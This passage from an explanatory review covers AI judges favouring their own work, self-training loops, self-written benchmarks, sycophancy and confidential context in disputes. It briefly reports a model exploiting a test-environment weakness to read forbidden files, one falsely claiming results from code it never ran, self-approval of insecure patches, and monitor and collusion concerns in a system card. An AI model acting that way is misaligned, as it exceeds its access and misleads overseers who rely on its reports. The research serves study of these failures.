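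When the researchers also gave two different models the same post-training examples, the bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper labels the starting models as post-trained, but they must be the base versions, since it gives different figures for the post-trained ones.) Shared training seems to make two models' preferences more alike. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that some related models favoured each other's image captions. They suspect this happened because the models' developers had reused components and training examples.

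Post-training is unlikely to be the original source, though. In one pairing, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 25.6 points and the post-trained version 0.2. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, contrary to most studies that look only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Part of the conflict probably comes from the paper's measure, which makes a judge that writes badly look biased even if it picks answers at random. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, had a measured bias of 41.7 points when paired with a model 140 times its size.

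### Tests of one cause against another

Several experiments from 2026 try to separate these explanations. Pombal and colleagues asked nine openly released judges whether they had written each text, and compared their answers with how leniently they graded. On programs, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognized its own work and 0.72 when it did not. The gap was smaller on medical conversations (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error on simple instructions. This fits the self-recognition explanation, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program as its own because the program looks correct to it, in which case the claim and the lenient grade would both come from the same impression of quality.

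The researchers also compared texts of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable, the ratio for programs was still 1.48, so familiarity does not seem to fully explain the bias there. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical conversations, and for simple instructions it was 0.94, which indicates no clear bias either way. However, a quarter is a broad grouping, and a judge's own texts could still have been the most predictable in it.

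Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested models on work that contained none of their own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over, and then scored all the selections. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model behind them half the time, against 10% by chance. Yet when the selections were unlabelled, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This analysis excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores.

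The researchers then added a label, either "your own selection" or "another language model", to selections that the judge had previously scored about equally. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them. In a follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

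Chae and colleagues take this as evidence that the cause is recognition rather than familiarity. It is good evidence that a belief about authorship can change a score, but weaker evidence against familiarity, because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, which left little room for the judge to prefer its own phrasing.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical experiment with more recent models, found by contrast that naming the model behind each answer slightly weakened the judges' bias towards their own work. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. The researchers hid which model had written each answer and told the judges not to guess. Every judge still favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than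 the other seven judges did. When the researchers revealed the models' names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell by about 0.09 positions.

So hiding names did not solve the problem here. The judges may have already recognised their own answers from the text, or recognition may have played little part. The labels also differed from those of Chae and colleagues, since "your own" directly identifies an answer as the judge's, while a model's name does so only if the judge knows which model it is. Ansari and colleagues compare judges only with one another, so a judge would also appear biased if it applied its own medical standards consistently and had written its answers to meet them.

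### Which precaution fits which cause

No single cause explains all these results. The mix of causes probably varies with the task, so relying on one precaution is risky. The table lists the expected effects of two precautions that take little effort.

| Cause | Removing names and labels | Having another model reword both documents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Helps, unless the wording gives the author away | Helps if it removes the telltale wording |
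| Familiar wording | No effect | Helps if both texts become about equally predictable to the judge |
| Blind spots | No effect | No effect, because the mistake survives |
| Learned standards | No effect | Helps with tone, less with choices about what to include |

Rewording is risky in a legal dispute because changing "may" to "must" can alter a claim. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a way to counter familiarity without changing the documents: combine several AI judges and give less weight to any judge for which a text is unusually predictable. A tribunal would need each model's word probabilities to do this, and a commercial model may not provide them.

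In the builder's case, deleting the line that names the drafting assistant would be sensible and do no harm. Rewording the claim and the owner's reply in one plain style might also make the comparison fairer. But the reworded claim would still contain the wrong interest date, and to catch it someone has to work out the interest from the contract without relying on the model that misread it.

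## Models that grade their own output in training and testing

When a judge overrates one claim, one owner overpays. But AI developers also train models on other models' verdicts and on their own, so a bias in those verdicts can carry over into the next version of the model, which may draft and judge thousands of claims. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training improves a model by its own standards but not at the task.

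### A small preference over twenty rounds

In a basic self-training loop, the developer gives a model a large set of requests, and the model writes several answers to each. The same model, now prompted to act as judge, scores the answers or compares them in pairs. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make the winning answers more probable, and the adjusted model begins the next round.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a model opens half its payment claims with a summary and half with the first invoice, and both openings are equally good. It writes two claims per request. When only one of them has a summary, the judge picks that one 55% of the time. If *p* is the share of claims with a summary and *q* is the judge's preference (0.55), then the share among the winners is

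new share = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*

The first term covers requests where both claims have a summary, and the second covers those where only one does. In the first round, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525. If training reproduces the mix of winners exactly, 52.5% of the next model's claims will have a summary.

The judge may be the newly trained model or a frozen copy of the original. With the frozen copy, *q* stays at 0.55. For the updated judge, suppose the preference grows with the habit, so that *q* = 0.5 + 0.1*p*, which also starts at 0.55.

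| Rounds | Claims with a summary, frozen judge | Claims with a summary, updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 62% | 64% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| 20 | 89% | 96% |

Freezing the judge slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The drift would be hard to detect from the judge's own verdicts, because after ten rounds the frozen judge would prefer the trained model's claims to the original model's only 51.2% of the time. Real training is messier, and developers usually mix in other data. The numbers would also be the same if summaries made claims better, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes that useful learning from drift.

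### From written principles to lists of criteria

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) was an early large step towards models supervising models. Its method replaced human labels for harmful answers with a short list of written principles, partly to avoid collecting new labels whenever the developers changed the objective.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers over three rounds of training. They argued that human ratings could become a bottleneck, and that a separate, frozen judge cannot improve along with the model. The model improved at both answering and judging, and it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that ranking also relies on a model as judge.

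Some theory supports such loops. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. This rewards the same familiar wording that may bias a judge, yet the paper points to experiments in which such rewards beat specially trained judges on reasoning tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model's most probable answer is often right on problems it mostly understands. The same reward would reinforce the model's mistakes on problems it misunderstands.

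Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces a single overall verdict with a list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the list from a reference answer and labels each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. A judge then checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. For example, if four items have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, an answer that meets only the first two gets a reward of 5/7.

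Papers differ in which model they use as the judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model, which compares each answer with the others on one criterion at a time. An answer that beats six of the seven others scores 6/7. All the answers come from versions of one model, so the judge can't favour its own model over a different one, but it could still favour the answers most typical of its own style. *Autorubric* (2026) instead trained a small Qwen model with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Fifty training steps cost about 12 dollars in judging fees, so at this scale saving money is a weak reason to have a model judge itself. The average score on held-out requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the higher figure is from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by its score on those same requests, which inflates the gain.

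In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes its own criteria and earns a reward for meeting them. It normally also earns a reward for meeting criteria from outside, but if that reward has a weight of zero, the model is judged only by criteria it wrote itself. The method keeps the number of criteria within a set range to discourage the model from writing only a few trivial ones, though a longer list can also be easy to meet.

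Detailed criteria don't guarantee careful marking. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for "vacuous credit" by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards the point. For the builder's claim, this would mean deleting the invoice dates and checking whether the judge still agrees that every invoice is dated.

### Rewriting that improves the score but not the work

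A model can also grade itself without any training. In self-refinement, it writes an answer, lists the faults, rewrites the answer, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this over as many as ten rounds. Six models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The paper also reports results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on the other two tasks, writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts and solving mathematics problems.

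One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human scored this translation −11 on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4 then rewrote it twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but didn't correct the errors about the rats and the diabetes. The human score was still −11 after these rewrites, while GPT-4 raised its own score to a perfect 0.

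Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the score a model gives its own output minus the true score. They mostly estimated the true score by automatically comparing the output with a reference translation, but a graduate student scored a sample of the Yoruba translations. Over ten rounds, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations did not measurably improve, though they became more fluent and easier to understand according to another automatic measure. Self-bias also grew on the other two tasks. On the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every concept rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, but the model's estimate of its progress rose faster.

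Some of this growth would probably occur with any judge that makes random mistakes. If a loop keeps only the rewrites that score higher, it also keeps those that the judge overrated by accident. The same applies to choosing the best of many answers, as in self-training. When Llama 2 7B picked its best translation from 32 attempts, it overrated the winner by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 points with a single attempt. The researchers ran no control with other models' work, so these figures show that the model overrated its own translations, but not that it favoured them over other models' translations.

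Another of their experiments is better evidence that models prefer their own style. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini each paraphrased translations by a separate system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but all three models overrated them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, and GPT-3.5 had not overrated them as much.

Accurate outside feedback made a large difference. A separate program with access to the reference translation marked the location and severity of each error, without giving the correction. With this help, all three models' translations improved, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two rewrites. The models could evidently fix mistakes they had failed to find. But this kind of feedback is rarely available in practice, because people who need a translation seldom have a correct one already.

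### Judging a model trained on one's own answers

When a model judges a "student", a smaller model trained on its answers, it may favour habits that the student learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. Two students then answered test questions, and the two models that had supplied their training data judged their answers.

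The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. In an invented example, GPT-4o awards its student 60% of the wins and Gemini awards the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 percentage points too high, or 20% of the average. The final score is the mean of that 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its own student. Both judges grade the same answers, so a better student does not by itself raise the score.

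The score was 23.6% for the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
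| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect does not appear in every pair. All the large scores in the main experiment involved Gemini, while the scores for GPT-4o against Llama were −0.1% and 1.7%. GPT-4o and Llama may tend to prefer similar answers.

Recognition seems to matter little here. The judges identified their students' answers no better than chance, although a small trained program correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

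How the stronger models' output enters training also matters. When they only chose between pairs of answers, rather than writing answers for the students to copy, the score was 5.2%. This is somewhat reassuring for self-training loops that use only a model's verdicts, although the experiment covered one round of training and a loop repeats the process. When Li and colleagues diluted the training answers with other material, leakage fell roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

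A judge from another company could therefore still be related to the builder's assistant, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data for the owner to find out.

### Tests that a model writes and marks

Developers have also begun to use models to produce whole benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and each then graded all the translations of its own texts. On average across the four languages, each model ranked itself first.

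The table shows how many places higher, out of three, a model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests. The researchers isolated the effect of writing the test by having an independent program do the marking, and the effect of marking by using texts written by people.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
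| Marks the answers | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes and marks | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, the combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone. It is less clear whether the two biases add together, because the marking figures come from different texts and, for Gemini and GPT-4.1, are higher than the combined figures.

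A model can score higher on a test it wrote even if the marking is fair. When a model had to write both a text and its reference translation, it tended to write texts that were easier for it to translate. Each model also repeated itself in its own way in languages it handled poorly. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara got stuck repeating a phrase, and Gemini was slightly better than the other models at translating these texts cleanly. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias from writing the test.

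The problem was smaller in widely used languages. On general questions in English, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. For GPT-4.1 it was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, so proficiency in the language can't fully explain the bias. The three models also ranked clearly weaker models consistently, which suggests that self-written tests are most misleading when the models being compared are close in ability, as they often are when someone is choosing between leading models.

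### Anthropic's checks on Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of lenient self-grading. Claude graded records of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. The testers told it that each record came from either another instance of Claude or another company's leading model. Claude graded the same record about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when it was labelled as Claude's. Anthropic calls this bias quite low but the first clear case since Claude Opus 4.7, and says the concern is that similar models might collude.

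An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of it, Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured records labelled as Claude's, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a difference of less than 0.2 points.

These tests measure only the effect of a label, so they do not show whether Claude is more lenient towards unlabelled text in its own style, or whether it misses faults it would make itself.

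That limitation matters because Claude helped to evaluate Claude. In one analysis, a Claude-based investigator read records of the new model's behaviour with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Claude Opus 4.8 was the monitor in tests of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. The card also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Anthropic also used outside testers, one of whom saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

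### Where an outside check decides

The case for self-grading is much stronger when something other than a model's opinion can reject bad work. *PrismaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write programs that produce images and other visual output. The system first runs each program and gives a zero to any that fails to run. The judge scores only the rest, so a lenient judge can't raise the score of a program that failed.

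Proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof by fixed rules, offer an even stricter test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Nobody has to rely on Claude's opinion of such a proof. A model can still usefully grade its own attempts along the way, since a bad guess about which one is promising only wastes time.

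The check does have to take place. The September system card describes an early version of Mythos 5.1 that wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that the second had won "in my runs", although the model couldn't run code. It also matters who wrote the check, because a model that writes both a program and its tests may repeat the same misreading in both. Similarly, a proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove.

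When no program can verify an answer, a reliable document may serve as a partial check. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge grades answers against a source passage that is withheld from the model in training. The judge can still misread the passage, but its grades no longer depend only on which answers seem plausible.

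## Judging work in the conversation that produced it

Suppose the builder finishes the payment claim and then asks the assistant, in the same chat, whether the claim is sound. The model and the text of the claim are the same as they would be in a new chat, but here the claim appears as the assistant's own earlier reply, and the person asking is someone the assistant has been helping for an hour. Either difference might affect the answer. The experiments on self-preference used fresh contexts, so they could not detect such an effect.

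### The same work in three layouts

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on where in the conversation the work appears. In the same-turn layout, the user asks the model in one message to do the work and rate it, and a single reply contains both. In the later-turn layout, the work is in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context layout, the user pastes the work into a new conversation, by default without saying who wrote it. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate work more favourably in the first two layouts than in the third.

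The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. On one task, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix faults reported in real software, and rated each patch out of ten for correctness. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that there would be wrong patches to catch. On another, every patch contained a security flaw, and the models rated the risk and decided whether to approve the patch. Other tasks covered ethical essays, multiple-choice questions and risky actions on a computer, such as forwarding a confidential document.

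For the correctness task, the paper reports AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the later-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. The judge therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context, and 8 to 11 in 100 when the patch appeared as its own work.

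The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. In the text, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the caption of the matching chart, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same model's patches as a comparison. The caption is probably right, because the lower figures come from a model judging its own work and the patches in the chart are GPT-5's.

Most of the damage came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. If claims behave like patches, a builder could gain a lot by staying in the old conversation, but mainly when the claim is unsound.

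In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own work. A fivefold rise could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many patches were approved. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The bias appeared in every model, though not on every task.

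### A label, a position and a real author

Telling the judge that it wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in fresh contexts, labelled as the judge's own work, labelled as another model's work, or unlabelled. Each model's average ratings under these conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Perceived risk dropped much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, even with no statement about who wrote it.

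This is compatible with the small effect of an "own" label that Chae and colleagues found, since half a point in ten leaves room for an effect of about that size. But it means that deleting the assistant's name from the claim, a sensible precaution in a fresh context, would achieve little in the builder's original chat, where the claim's position already implies who wrote it.

Position alone is usually not enough to produce the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch where the judge's own reply would be, the bias mostly shrank or disappeared. This rules out the explanation that the fresh-context question just makes models stricter, because they would also have been stricter with other models' patches. The researchers conclude that the judge must recognise its own work in some way, though they don't establish how; familiar wording is one possibility.

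There are exceptions. Models also underrated the risk of some computer actions that the researchers had written in advance and presented as the model's own. The results for essays by other authors that were presented as the model's own are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, models were more often lenient than harsh towards these essays, but the paper's ranking of the ten models shows seven becoming harsher on average.

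The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently change the bias.

A simpler experiment suggests that just seeing its earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and the advice was blank.

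Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A judge in the builder's chat might therefore defend its draft until someone objects, and then concede too much. The builder is the person best placed to object in that chat.

Khullar and colleagues point out that their tasks and prompts were simple. They did not study long projects with many turns, or what happens when a summary replaces the earlier text. In the same-turn layout, they reused work from a model that had not been asked for a rating, so they may have underestimated the effect. The builder's conversation could run to hundreds of messages, and nobody knows whether the bias would grow as it went on or disappear once the product had compressed the draft into a summary.

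It is also uncertain how many more faults a fresh context would reveal. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference was too small to show which did better. The fresh session had a clearer advantage over a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. An earlier version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that one run's records could not be verified.

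### Why tests on stored examples miss the problem

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of work with known faults, typically written by people or other models. Such a test misses most of the bias, even if the developer presents each item as the judge's own earlier reply, because the judge did not write it. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, AUROC on another model's patches was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn layouts, as high as in a fresh context.

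An approval threshold based on stored patches could be too low for patches the model has just written. Suppose the model gives stored patches an average of 4 out of 10 if they fail and 8 if they work, so the developer approves anything above 6. If the model then rates patches it has just written and the failing ones average 6, about half of them will pass, assuming their scores are spread evenly around that average.

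According to the caption, Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, so the AUROC comparison changes the judge as well as the judge's relationship to the work. The change of judge alone is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5 was equally accurate in a fresh context, and across pairings of judges and writers, the bias was concentrated where both were the same model.

A tribunal that tested its system on old claims drafted by lawyers could make the same mistake. To find the bias, it would have to let the model draft claims and then judge them in the same conversation. It would also need enough naturally flawed drafts, because adding flaws afterwards makes the text less the model's own.

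Developers may still choose the riskier layout because a follow-up question is easy to add and can save money by reusing the computation already done on the conversation.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors in both places. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer given was 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply. Since the model knew the right answer, ignorance can't explain why it didn't correct its own reply.

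Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 20% of the same errors in its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Across 14 openly released models that do not write out long reasoning first, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on tests ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

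Training data seems to be an important cause. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples developers use for training. The typical example contained none in several ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

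Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether they read an error in the user's message or in their own reply. Artificially shifting the activity towards the pattern for user messages made the models correct more of their own errors. This is good evidence that where a text appears in a conversation can itself make a model less likely to correct it.

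The two experiments set different tasks, which can explain why self-attribution bias fades when another model wrote the work, yet Tsui's models failed to correct errors that were mostly not their own. Tsui's models continued a reply that already contained an error, without being asked to check it, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. This difference may also explain why reasoning closed the gap in one experiment and not in the other. A tribunal's judge would receive an explicit request, so the rating experiment is the closer guide.

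The 64.5% should not be taken as the share of mistakes that models miss in everyday use. Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have corrected those the first time. They may have been unable to catch the rest however the errors were presented, as with the misread interest clause in the builder's contract.

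### Leniency towards the user

A judge might also go easy on the builder no matter who drafted the claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy towards a text's author in five AI assistants, which they asked to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. The comments became more positive when the user added "I wrote" or "I really like" to the request, and more negative when the user said they disliked the text.

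*ELEPHANT*, a 2026 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tested 11 models on moral conflicts described from one side or the other. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever side was asking that it was not in the wrong. If the builder and the owner each consulted an assistant, both could be reassured.

A tribunal would see both accounts at once, which ought to make this harder. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested that situation with 60 disputes over matters such as shared property, loans and inheritance. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account was labeled "my side" and which came first, then asked the model to choose a side.

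Both models tested leaned heavily towards the user. GPT-4.1's support for a side rose by an average of 9.34 logits when that side was the user's. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and a shift of that size can turn a 99% chance of siding with one party into a 99% chance of siding with the other. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the average shift was 16.10 logits. In a minority of the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

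Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user reduced the bias but did not remove it, and asking it not to be sycophantic made it lean significantly against the user. The researchers also showed it the verdict of a copy that had been given only random letters to identify the parties. GPT-4.1 adopted that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not.

Other models can overcorrect without any such instruction. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) asked four models to settle factual bets between the user and a friend, so that one person's win was the other's loss. All four favoured the user in ordinary questions where nobody else stood to lose, but in the bets Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large favoured the friend. All four also favoured whichever answer came last, and the bias towards the user was stronger when the user's answer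 came last. The builder's being the user may therefore affect the AI's judgment, but an owner can't assume that the AI will side with the builder.

### Long conversations and stored memory

One sentence saying "my side" gives a model much less context than an hour of shared work. The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues found that profiles and memories of a user often make models more agreeable. Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement only where a user's claim called for correction or doubt.

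One study gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with and without other material in the context. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Length alone did not produce the effect. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions on mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. Conversations that revealed something about a user raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different invented user. The profile's influence also weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message. Unrelated conversations did make Llama 4 Scout more agreeable in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, so the effect of unrelated conversation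 probably depends on its content, the model or the measure of agreement.

The user's manner made a larger difference than most of these additions did. With no profile or earlier conversation, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. A builder who insists throughout drafting that the claim is beyond dispute may create more pressure to agree than the length of the conversation does.

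Part of the problem may be that good qualities in a helper are bad ones in a judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities they selected as likely to reward sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony criteria rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Copies of a small Llama model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite qualities. The gap was small but appeared for all 20 qualities.

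The effect of memory in real products is less clear. After a ChatGPT update made the model more sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI reported that user memory made the problem worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

### Help followed by judgment

None of these experiments has a model help one party and then rule on a dispute between that party and an opponent. The studies of patches include real earlier work but no opponent, the studies of disputes and bets include an opponent but no earlier help, and the studies of memory measure how a model answers its user. In a real case, the tribunal would also be the one asking for a ruling, so the request would refer to the builder as a third person from earlier in the conversation rather than as "me". That could remove much of the model's tendency to favour the user, or the earlier conversation could sustain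 it.

A direct test would have to separate loyalty to the builder from attachment to the draft. The assistant could spend an hour helping the builder with something unrelated, such as a dispute over van insurance, and then judge a payment claim that a lawyer wrote. In a second version, it would give the same help to the owner, and in a third, to a stranger. The claim, the reply and the tribunal's question would stay the same, so a consistent difference between the awards would come from whom the assistant had helped.

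To measure attachment to the draft, the researchers would then have the assistant write the claim from a neutral set of facts supplied by the tribunal, with neither party in the conversation. They would compare its award in that conversation with its award on the identical claim in a fresh context. Both parts of the test should leave out anything like the builder's remark about 60,000 dollars, because the figure might lead the judge to lower the award and so hide a bias in the builder's favour.

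## Whether a judge can disregard what it was told in confidence

If a judge has the builder's private remarks about the 60,000 dollars and the doubtful invoice in its context, it could repeat them to the owner. It could also keep them to itself and still let them change the award.

### Disclosure and silent use

Disclosure leaves evidence in the ruling. If the ruling mentions the 60,000 dollars, the builder can see that the system broke his confidence, and the owner can respond to the figure. An instruction not to repeat private remarks may prevent disclosure, and a tribunal can check the ruling for such remarks before issuing it.

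Silent use leaves nothing to check for. Suppose the contract and invoices support an award of 90,000 dollars, but the judge drifts a third of the way towards the figure it has in its context:

award = 90,000 − ⅓ × (90,000 − 60,000) = 80,000

The judge can justify 80,000 dollars by allowing a little less for the extra work and a little more for the delay, and each adjustment may look reasonable. The builder has lost 10,000 dollars by being frank and can't prove it.

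The owner is at risk too. Suppose the builder also remarked that the owner had refused to pay two earlier contractors. That may be untrue, or the contractors may have done bad work, but the owner can't answer an accusation that never appears in the ruling. A mediator who meets one side privately, in a caucus, normally promises not to repeat what that side says, but that promise doesn't prevent the mediator from using the information without mentioning it.

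Psychologists call the drift towards 60,000 anchoring. People's estimates of an uncertain amount tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an absurd one. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after being asked whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit.

### What human judges could and could not ignore

Courts commonly presume that judges can disregard inadmissible information they have heard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested that presumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* At five training conferences, 265 sitting judges from American state and federal courts decided short written cases. For each case, some judges read an extra passage containing information that the law required them to disregard, and others did not.

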